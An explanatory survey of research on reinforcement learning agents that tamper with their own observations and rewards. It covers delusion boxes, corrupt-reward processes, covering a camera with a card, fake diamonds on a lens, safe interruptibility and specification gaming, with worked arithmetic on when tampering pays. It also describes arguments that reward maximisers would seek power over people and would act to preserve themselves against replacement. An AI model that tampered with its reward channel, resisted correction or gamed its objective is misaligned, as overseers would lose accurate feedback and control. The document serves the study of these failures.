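# Reinforcement learning agents that interfere with the delivery of their own observations and rewards

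## How observations and rewards reach a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, chooses actions, receives observations and rewards in return, and learns which actions bring more reward. The reward is a number, and the designers decide what earns it. They hope that an agent that collects a lot of reward will also do the job they had in mind. Outside a simulation, the reward reaches the agent through a chain of physical things, such as a camera, a cable, a program on another computer, or a person at a keyboard. This chain, called the agent's delivery process, is part of the same world that the agent acts on. An agent that can affect the delivery process could therefore raise its reward without doing the job. An intervention in the delivery process is an action that changes what the process delivers without changing what it is meant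 to report.

"Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, is the best-known argument that capable agents would interfere with the delivery of their own observations and rewards. This account follows a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, in which Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, goes through the paper's six assumptions.

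### The loop

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

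By design, those numbers don't specify how to find cans. The designers use the reward to express what they want, and the agent has to learn how to achieve it. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture pieces and lose the game. Such a reward is misspecified, meaning that it rewards the wrong thing even when all the information it is based on is accurate. This is a different problem from an agent interfering with the delivery process.

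Everything the agent has done and received so far makes up its history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) writes the history up to step $t$ as

$$h_{1:t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t,$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $e$ is a percept, a pair made up of one observation and one reward between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it takes any history and returns a probability for each possible next action. The environment, in the same notation, takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. The reward sits inside the percept, right beside the observation. From where the agent stands both are incoming data.

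In the simpler textbook version, the agent sees a "state" that contains everything about the past that could affect the future, so it can forget the rest. An agent that sees only part of its situation, or does not yet know how the situation works, needs the history.

According to Cohen, the agent first learns from what followed its past actions to predict the observations and rewards that would follow the actions it is considering. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of problem as learning to label photographs from labelled examples. The agent then selects the actions that it predicts will bring the most reward.

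### How far ahead the agent looks

"The most reward" needs a definition, because an action can pay now and cost later. The usual choice is the return, a sum of the rewards still to come. If the task ends at some final step $T$, as a game does, the return after step $t$ is simply $R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$. If the task has no end, that sum may be infinite, and the standard remedy is to give later rewards less weight:

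$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

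The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the agent takes into account. If there is a fixed final step, the horizon ends there, because later rewards have no weight. With discounting of the kind above, the weights never reach zero, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon, the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. This number is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. With $\varepsilon$ at one per cent, the effective horizon is 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$, 459 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 4,600 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

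These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step from its ordinary work, but could instead spend ten steps receiving nothing and then receive 0.6 per step forever. The ordinary work is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ and the alternative is worth $0.6\,\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma)$, so the alternative is better only if $\gamma^{10} > 5/6$, or $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.982. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ should therefore continue its ordinary work, while an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ should choose the alternative, even though their environments are the same.

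Intervening in the delivery process will often be this kind of detour, requiring effort and risk before the extra reward arrives. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent should not bother with the large-scale interventions he worries about.

### Agents that know the rules and agents that must learn them

A chess program starts with a great deal. Its programmers can hand it the rules as code, so it can work out exactly what position any move leads to. People usually describe AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and chess, as reinforcement learning. Cohen thinks "optimal control" might be the better name, since these programs have a model of their environment from the start and only need to find a good way to play in it. (He adds that this is not quite right either. The rules do not say what the opponent will do, and the programs get round that by playing against themselves.)

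A task can be hard even when the agent knows the rules. Sutton and Barto point out that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The difficulty in such cases is calculation, because the agent already knows how its moves change the state of the task.

Nobody can give an agent a program that computes the effects of its actions in the real world, so the agent has to learn those effects from its own history. "I don't have a program for the real world," Cohen tells his interviewers, and he says the most economically useful tasks he can think of all involve acting in it.

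*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes known from unknown environments using two quantities, one that determines how actions change the state of the world and one that determines how much reward each state brings. In a known environment, the agent knows both. In an unknown environment, both are hidden. Each then has a probability distribution over its possible values, and the agent's past states, actions and rewards are its evidence about the true values.

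An agent in an unknown environment must learn both what its actions do and what its reward depends on. It can infer what the reward depends on only from past rewards, and more than one explanation may fit them.

### A box, a camera and a number

Textbook diagrams show the reward as an arrow running directly from the environment to the agent. Sutton and Barto recognise that this is an idealisation. They write that in robots and animals the machinery that computes the reward is presumably inside the body. They still place it outside the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This requirement defines the boundary between agent and environment, but it does not protect the computer that works out the reward. That computer is part of the environment, which the agent's actions can affect.

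Cohen's running example assumes away the hard problem of measuring how good things are. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Somebody who wants a better world and has a capable learning agent might try the obvious plan of showing the agent the number, letting it learn how its actions change the number, and having it pick actions that make the number go up.

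One of the interviewers asks Cohen why we couldn't tell the agent in words to make the world better, instead of giving it a numerical reward. Cohen replies that it is unclear how the procedure that selects the agent's actions would use the text. He does not think the problem is impossible, but he has seen no convincing solution. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but as Cohen describes ChatGPT, its developers achieved this partly by having people rate pieces of text and training the model to do well according to those ratings. The ratings are also rewards, and they too have to get from a person to a machine.

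So the number must travel from the box to the agent. Cohen points a camera at the display, runs the image through a program that recognises digits, and feeds the result to the agent as its reward. Taken slowly, the chain has these links:

| Link | What it hands on | An action that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| The box | A correct number for how good the world is | Making the world better or worse |
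| The space in front of the camera | Light from the display | Holding up a slip of paper with another number on it |
| The camera | An image | Altering the image before it leaves the camera |
| The digit-reading program | The number it finds in the image | Rewriting the program |
| The wire to the agent's computer | That number, as a signal | Sending a different signal down the wire |
| A memory cell in that computer | The value that the agent's algorithm treats as reward | Overwriting the cell |

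Only the first row involves the intended task, which is what the designers want done. Suppose the world rates 0.4. The box shows 0.4, the camera films it, the program reads it, and the agent receives 0.4. Then somebody puts a piece of paper marked "1" between the box and the lens. The camera films the paper, and every later link works perfectly. The agent receives 1, although the box still shows 0.4 and the world is no better.

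In Everitt and colleagues' terminology, the implemented reward function is the program or person that turns information about the world into the reward number. Here, it is the digit-reading program. Using the slip of paper is input tampering, because it changes the information the function receives but not the function itself. Rewriting the program is reward-function tampering. Their definition of reward-function tampering includes tampering with the program's output, which covers the last two rows of the table. They also distinguish the observed reward, the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, the number that would encourage the intended task. In Cohen's example, the two are equal at every step as long as nobody interferes with the chain.

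The magic box is fanciful, but the rest of the set-up is ordinary. Economic data from a financial terminal, sent over the internet, could replace the box. Cohen says this would be essentially the same, though probably strictly worse, because people do not care only about GDP. The reward could also come from a person who types into a computer how satisfied they are with the world, which Cohen calls the ultimate example of reinforcement learning. That person would then be one of the links through which the reward reaches the agent.

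### What happens if the agent's actions can reach the chain?

An agent in this position can get a higher number in two ways. It can improve the world, which the box, the camera and the program will then report accurately, or it can interfere with how the reward is delivered. Using a slip of paper to interfere may raise the reward more than years of good work. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions under which an agent has an instrumental goal (a goal it has only as a means to reward) to cause an event: it must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward it observes. Using the slip of paper can meet both. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) states that reward hijacking "is just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) go further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information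 Theory*, arguing that a generally intelligent agent of this kind would seek power over people to control its own reward. Whether either claim is right depends on what the agent comes to believe about the source of its reward, on its horizon, on what it can do, and on whether it chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward.

### The word "wireheading"

Wireheading is an older and looser name for seeking reward by acting on the reward signal itself, and the wire was originally a real one. In the early 1950s, James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University, and Peter Milner, a graduate student who taught him to implant electrodes, were stimulating the brains of rats. They discovered by accident that the stimulation could act as a reward, and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954).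 According to Olds's own account, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), one electrode missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a shock. After a day without food, the same rat learned to run to the point in a maze where the current came on, and it stopped there every time instead of going on to the food.

Olds then let the rats control the current themselves. The first rat given a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat stimulated its brain more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also endured far more painful foot shocks while crossing a grid to reach the current than hungry rats would endure to reach food.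 Everitt and colleagues repeat the popular claim that the rats forgot even to eat and sleep, but Olds recorded rats sleeping.

The *wirehead* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, gives science-fiction slang for someone addicted to electrical brain stimulation as the word's probable origin. Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers" (1969) features a man with an implant in his skull that stimulates his pleasure centres. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) describes him as a "current" addict who by the end could do almost nothing else. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the word to programs, sometimes meaning any interference with the reward and sometimes only tampering with the reward function. The rats are an imperfect model for what Cohen has in mind, because people implanted the electrode and wired it to the lever, and the rat only had to press it. An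 agent that intervened in its own delivery process would have to work out how to do so itself.

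## Formal models in which an agent can change what it is shown

An exact definition of interference with the delivery of observations and rewards requires comparing what the agent received with what it should have received. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning cannot express that comparison, so researchers have extended it.

### Why the ordinary model cannot express tampering

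The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s)$. In the partially observable version, the agent sees an observation $O(s)$ instead of the state. Both $R$ and $O$ are fixed functions of the state.

The modeller chooses what counts as the state. For an agent that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest using the state of the entire universe as physics conceives of it. The state then includes Cohen's camera and any slip of paper in front of it. When the agent holds up the slip marked "1", the state changes because the lens now faces the paper instead of the display. The observation and reward functions stay the same. The first maps each state to whatever is in front of the camera, and the second maps each state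 to a number, which is 1 for this state. In the model, the agent has done its job by moving from a state with a low reward to one with a high reward.

Calling this tampering requires information that the model does not contain. One can add a second reward function for what the designers want and check where the two differ, or mark part of the state as the delivery process and specify how that part should behave. Everitt and colleagues note that rewriting the digit-reading program likewise counts as reward-function tampering only because people interpret that part of the environment as the reward function.

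A small extension lets the action affect the observation directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses an observation rule $O(o \mid s', a)$, in which the probability of seeing $o$ depends on both the action $a$ and the new state $s'$. The implemented reward $\tilde{R}(o)$ depends only on the observation, while the intended reward $R^*(s)$ depends on the true state. If some action shifts the observation regardless of the state, the agent can raise $\tilde{R}$ without changing $R^*$.

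### The delusion box

The idea of giving the agent control over its own observations is older. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divided the environment into two parts, an inner environment and a "delusion box". Every observation from the inner environment passes through the delusion box on its way to the agent, and the agent decides what the delusion box does with it. The agent's action has two components,

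$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action on the inner environment, $o^e_t$ is the observation that comes back, and $d_t$ is a small program that turns that observation into what the agent sees. At the start, $d_t$ passes everything through unchanged. Holding up the slip marked "1" corresponds to a program that always returns 1, whatever the true reading is.

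Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with such a device. The agents differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the delusion box? | Does it still see the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, to produce the observations that satisfy the goal | No |
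| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of which environment it is in | Not consistently | Yes |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument is a comparison of two values. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to its environment containing a delusion box, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the delusion box is worth at least $p \cdot 1$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p) \cdot 1$, because in a world without the device the agent could at best earn the full reward of 1. The first value exceeds the second when

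$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

With $\bar{r} = 0.6$ the agent switches to the device once $p$ passes about 0.71, and with $\bar{r} = 0.9$ once it passes about 0.91. These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes that honest work earns perfect reward in every world without a delusion box. A real comparison could favour the device at a lower $p$.

A goal-seeking agent halves the value of its goal with each step of delay. If reaching the goal without the delusion box takes ten steps and the shortest faked sequence of observations takes four, the agent will use the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{4-10}$, or 1 in 64. The prediction-seeking agent benefits from predictable observations, which it can program the box to produce. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for such observations, because output it programmed itself gives it no information about the inner environment except that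 a delusion box lies between the agent and that environment.

The differences in the last column of the table affect what each agent can do afterwards. A goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent has to replace all of its observations, so it can no longer observe its environment. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

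Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and modify the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program is either the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. The original agent can get a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, but loses that reward if the simpleton replaces it. Maximising reward is therefore the same objective as staying intact, and Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent would behave like an agent whose only task is to survive.

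Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. It also objects that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised to be a general way of avoiding self-delusion. The model assumes that the agent can use the delusion box without giving anything up, that the box works perfectly, and that the inner environment cannot affect it. It also assumes that the agent has explored enough to make $p$ as high as the argument requires. The model therefore describes what these agents would do with full control over their observations, but not how they would get that control.

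### Corrupt-reward decision processes

The delusion box model does not include the reward the agent should have received. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds this as an "inner reward", which a function $d_s$ converts into the reward the agent observes. The function depends on the state $s$, so if the agent has modified its sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the inner reward is. That model covers a single action, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to a sequence of decisions.

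Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process is an ordinary one with an extra component, the corruption function $C$. Each state has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, which plays the part of the intended reward, and an observed reward

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

Where the reward is not corrupted, $C_s$ leaves it unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that its reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then gives the maximum reading, so $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1 in the shower state. Another example is a real program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored well but lost every race. In this case, $C_s$ raises the reward in the states on the loop.

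In the boat race, the score was misspecified, though no sensor failed. The model represents this case in the same way as a broken sensor or deliberate hijacking of the reward channel, so it is good for describing that a reward is wrong but poor for describing the cause.

Without further assumptions, an agent that sees only the observed reward can't learn to pursue the true reward. The 2017 paper measures this failure by regret, which is the true reward the best policy for the environment would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

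The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function maps $x$ to $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel out, so the agent observes the same reward in both environments and behaves the same way. But its total true rewards in the two environments add up to the number of steps, $t$, so a policy that collects 8 over ten steps in one collects 2 in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is corrupt, or the reading for baking cakes is corrupt and the shower really is good.

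Because that result allows for every conceivable corruption, Everitt and colleagues also consider a much easier class of problems. In these, at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. On some problems in this class, the average regret per step of both agents approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that the designers cannot guarantee to be free of corruption. With ten such states, that is 0.9, and the maximum reward per step is 1.

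Even the agent that aims for true reward can fail. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best on the evidence. But there is another environment with identical observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward and some other state has a true reward of 1. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it makes the same choice in both. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how often such an agent would fail in practice. But it shows that treating reward as evidence rather than as the goal isn't enough to make an agent safe.

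This problem arises because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it gets no evidence against a state that exaggerates its own reward. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With what the 2017 paper calls decoupled feedback, the agent can also observe the rewards of states it is not in. If it observes 0 for the first state and 1 for the second from both states, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt. With at most $q$ corrupt states, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, in which case the majority of observations must be correct.

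### Observations with a setting that the agent can move

A corruption function belongs to the environment and never changes. The agent can walk into a corrupt state, but the model has no separate variable for the condition of the camera. The 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues adds one. In what they call a partially observed process with modifiable inputs, the observation is

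$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

$S_t$ contains the features of the world that matter to the task, such as the number on the display. $\Theta_t$ describes how those features currently relate to the observation. When the view is clear, $\Theta_t$ has a value that makes the picture show the number on the display. When a slip of paper blocks the view, $\Theta_t$ has a different value, and the picture shows "1" regardless of the number on the display. The agent's action at one step can change $\Theta$ at the next.

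This permits an exact definition. An agent tampers with its input when it moves $\Theta_t$ outside the range that the designers intended. The designers must allow a range because some changes are harmless. For example, if a robot sees through a camera on its head, the relationship between world and picture changes every time it turns its head. A rough way to check the relationship is to imagine changing the feature itself and ask whether the picture would change too. With the slip in place, changing the number on the display would not change the picture.

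Reward-function tampering works the same way on a different variable. Leaving out the history of earlier observations and actions, on which the reward may also depend, the two fit into one formula:

$$R_t = R\big(O(S_t; \Theta_t);\, \Theta^R_t\big).$$

Here $\Theta^R_t$ specifies the implemented reward function at time $t$. Input tampering changes $\Theta_t$, and reward-function tampering changes $\Theta^R_t$. The reward function is easier to test because its input is a string of bits, so engineers can run the digit-reading program on any image they like and check the result. They cannot test the function from the world to the image this way, because its input is a state of the world and they cannot present a camera with arbitrary ones.

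#### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering on a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent is meant to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In the version for reward-function tampering, one square sets the reward for a diamond and another sets the reward for a rock. Each reward switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both rewards to +1 and bring all the rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

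In the version for input tampering, the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. The implemented reward function counts the diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area. When the agent visits one square, a fake diamond covers part of its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to the camera lens. Another square adds fake rocks. Four fakes fill the view, and trying to add a fifth clears them all.

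The agent can complete the intended task by taking one step up, then one step right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stopping there. But the most rewarding policy is to visit the fake-diamond square until all four parts of the view show a diamond, and then walk to the goal area, which doesn't require moving the real diamond.

#### From action to reward

The 2021 paper uses causal influence diagrams to find incentives like this one. These are graphs in which a square represents a decision, a diamond represents something the agent tries to maximise, and a circle represents any other variable. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward.

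The intended path in the grid is $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. The agent pushes the diamond ($A_1$) into the goal area ($S_2$), the picture shows it there ($O_2$), and the reward function counts it ($R_2$). The other path is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. The agent steps on the special square ($A_1$), which puts a fake diamond on the lens ($\Theta_2$), the picture contains a diamond ($O_2$), and the reward function counts it ($R_2$). Both paths pass through the observation, and the reward function receives no other input that could distinguish them. Some proposed agent designs remove a path of this kind, for example by judging the future with the current reward function or by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world.

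A path in the diagram is necessary but not sufficient for an incentive to tamper, because the incentive also depends on the model's numerical values. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram contains the path.

#### When the agent needs the same picture

In this model, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation, which gives the agent a reason not to tamper with it. The agent's later actions depend on what it sees, so the diagram also has a path $O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$. An agent that fills its view with fake diamonds can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera without losing any information, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger.

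A shared observation provides less protection when the tampering is more precise. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent also has a single stream of observations, but it can rewrite the reward and leave the rest intact, so it loses nothing by tampering. A small card covering only the display in Cohen's example would be almost as precise, while fake diamonds over the whole view are much cruder.

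### The box and the camera in numbers

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its task as intended. It could instead use one step, with a reward of 0, to put a card that reads 1 in front of the camera, and then receive 1 at every later step.

| Horizon in steps | Honest work | Covering the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |

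From a horizon of three steps onwards, covering the camera wins. What the display reads behind the card makes no difference to these sums.

More generally, if honest work earns $r$ per step and the preparations take $k$ steps at zero reward, covering the camera is better when the horizon $h$ satisfies $h - k > rh$, or

$$h > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ and preparations that take 100 steps, tampering earns more than honest work only if the horizon exceeds 250 steps. With $r = 0.95$, the horizon must exceed 20 steps even for the one-step card. Longer preparations and higher rewards for honest work both raise the threshold, but a long enough horizon always favors tampering unless honest work already earns the maximum. For an agent that discounts its rewards and has no final step, the one-step card is better at $r = 0.6$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.6.

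The result changes if the agent also uses this camera to navigate and, with the card in place, often fails to notice that the card has slipped. If its reward after the first step then averages 0.7 instead of 1, covering the camera yields more total reward than leaving it uncovered only when the horizon is at least eight steps. If the average is 0.6 or less, covering it never yields more.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a stronger result from a stronger assumption. Its agent has an action called REWIRE, which fixes every future reward at a value $\bar{r}$, and the proof assumes that half of $\bar{r}$ is more than any legitimate reward. Rewiring then earns more than any course of action without tampering. The proof relies mainly on this assumption, which the card example does not meet, since half of 1 is less than 0.6. Covering the camera still earns more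 over ten steps, so a tampered reward does not have to be far larger than the honest one for tampering to be worthwhile.

These calculations all assume that the agent already knows what the card would do, but an agent that has never covered a camera would have to infer this.

### When people interrupt the agent

Several other research problems sound like this one. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how to keep an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions by a human operator, who might, for example, press a red button to stop a robot before it does damage.

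In one example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it receives no reward. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its designers consider carrying more important.

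Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so that nothing in the agent's observations has to change. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the one that the operator imposes, the agent follows

$$\theta_t I \, \pi^{\text{INT}} + (1 - \theta_t I)\, \pi,$$

where $I$ expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption and $\theta_t$ caps the probability that it takes effect. The cap starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy is as good as it would be if no interruption were ever going to happen again.

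Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced action does not lower the estimate. The related algorithm Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong give a case with $\gamma = 0.5$ in which one policy earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8, and another earns 1 per step, for a total of 2. If the operator interrupts the second policy at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less, and an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the first. Sarsa gains the property if it updates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

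In Orseau and Armstrong's model of interruption, a human overrides the agent's actions, whereas in tampering the agent changes its own observations and rewards. They also assume that the designers gave the agent a correct reward function, so their guarantee does not cover a safely interruptible agent that puts a card in front of its camera.

### When a reward exists but the agent does not see it

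If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody gives it negative feedback, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been watching. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) separates the reward from what the agent sees of it. The environment produces a reward $r^e_t$ at every step. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees a number $\hat{r}^e_t$ or nothing, written $\bot$. The monitor has its own states and rewards $r^m_t$, such as a negative reward for asking for feedback. The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, including the rewards it never sees.

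Under this definition, an agent gains nothing by breaking a sensor to avoid seeing negative rewards, because they count anyway. A learning algorithm may still get this wrong. In one example, an agent can go back and forth on one of two routes. The first gives a reward of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, for a total of 0. The second gives 2 and −10, for a total of −8. The agent sees a reward only if it asks for monitoring. If it treats a missing reward as zero, it will ask for monitoring only on the leg that gives 2, and wrongly conclude that the second route gives a total of 2 per round trip.

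Parisi and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained agents on a grid of nine squares with a goal worth 1 and penalty squares worth −10. The agent that treated missing rewards as zero crossed the penalty squares without monitoring and asked for monitoring only when there was a positive reward to see. An agent that learned a model of the environment's rewards, and used its predictions whenever a reward was missing, found the best policy in all three versions of the task.

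The proof that this last method works assumes a truthful monitor, one that shows either the true reward or nothing. It therefore does not cover the card in front of the camera, which shows a false reward, even though the general framework allows monitors to distort rewards.

Later work keeps the same division between task and monitor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent explore first and then assume the worst about any action whose outcome it still doesn't know. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table of learned rewards with a neural network. Its robot waters eight plants on a grid of 100 squares, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. With the network, the agent can use what it learned in places where it could see rewards to act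 in places where it never can, and it gets close to the best policy in some problems that a table can't solve.

The agent can also generalize incorrectly from what it has learned. To guard against this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train the agent to do well under the most pessimistic of several reward models. They too assume that every reward the agent sees is true.

### When an assistant hides information from a person

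An agent may also interfere with someone else's observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an AI assistant who share one reward function, which only the human knows at the start. Both see only part of the world. An action by the assistant interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but left the human better informed.

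Even an assistant with the same goals as the human sometimes has to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a piece of software, of which there are up to ten. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can't tell her and can only remove entries from the list. Its best option is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whichever one she picks will work.

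Each removal, on its own, destroys information. But if the human knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she could not do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when one judges whole policies in this way, there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, without interference.

The paper gives two further motives for interfering with what the human observes. An assistant may present a false choice to find out what the human prefers, if she would otherwise pick her favourite from the options in front of her. It may also simplify information for someone who makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values.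 A short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. In the model, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the paper's error parameter, the expected result is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because readers of the manual make more mistakes when the better setting is worth only 1.

In all these cases the assistant's reward depends on the actual state of the world and on what the assistant and the human do. A false picture helps the assistant only if it leads the human to act better or lets the assistant learn something it can later use on her behalf. The agent with the card, by contrast, receives its reward from the picture itself.

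## How this differs from a misspecified goal

An agent can collect reward without doing its job because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, or because it interferes with its own observations, for example by putting a card in front of its camera. Many writers use one name for both problems, but they need different fixes. A misspecified reward function rewards the wrong thing even when it receives accurate information, so the designers need a better one. If the agent has broken the link between the world and the reward signal, a better reward function would receive the same false information as the old one.

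### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it. The paper points out that a fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the top of the blue one. The height measurement was accurate throughout, but height alone was not an adequate measure of stacking.

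"Reward hacking" means much the same, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. It describes two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward itself is flawed, and the designers have to change what the agent is rewarded for. In the other, the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a bug or a gap that they have to fix. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

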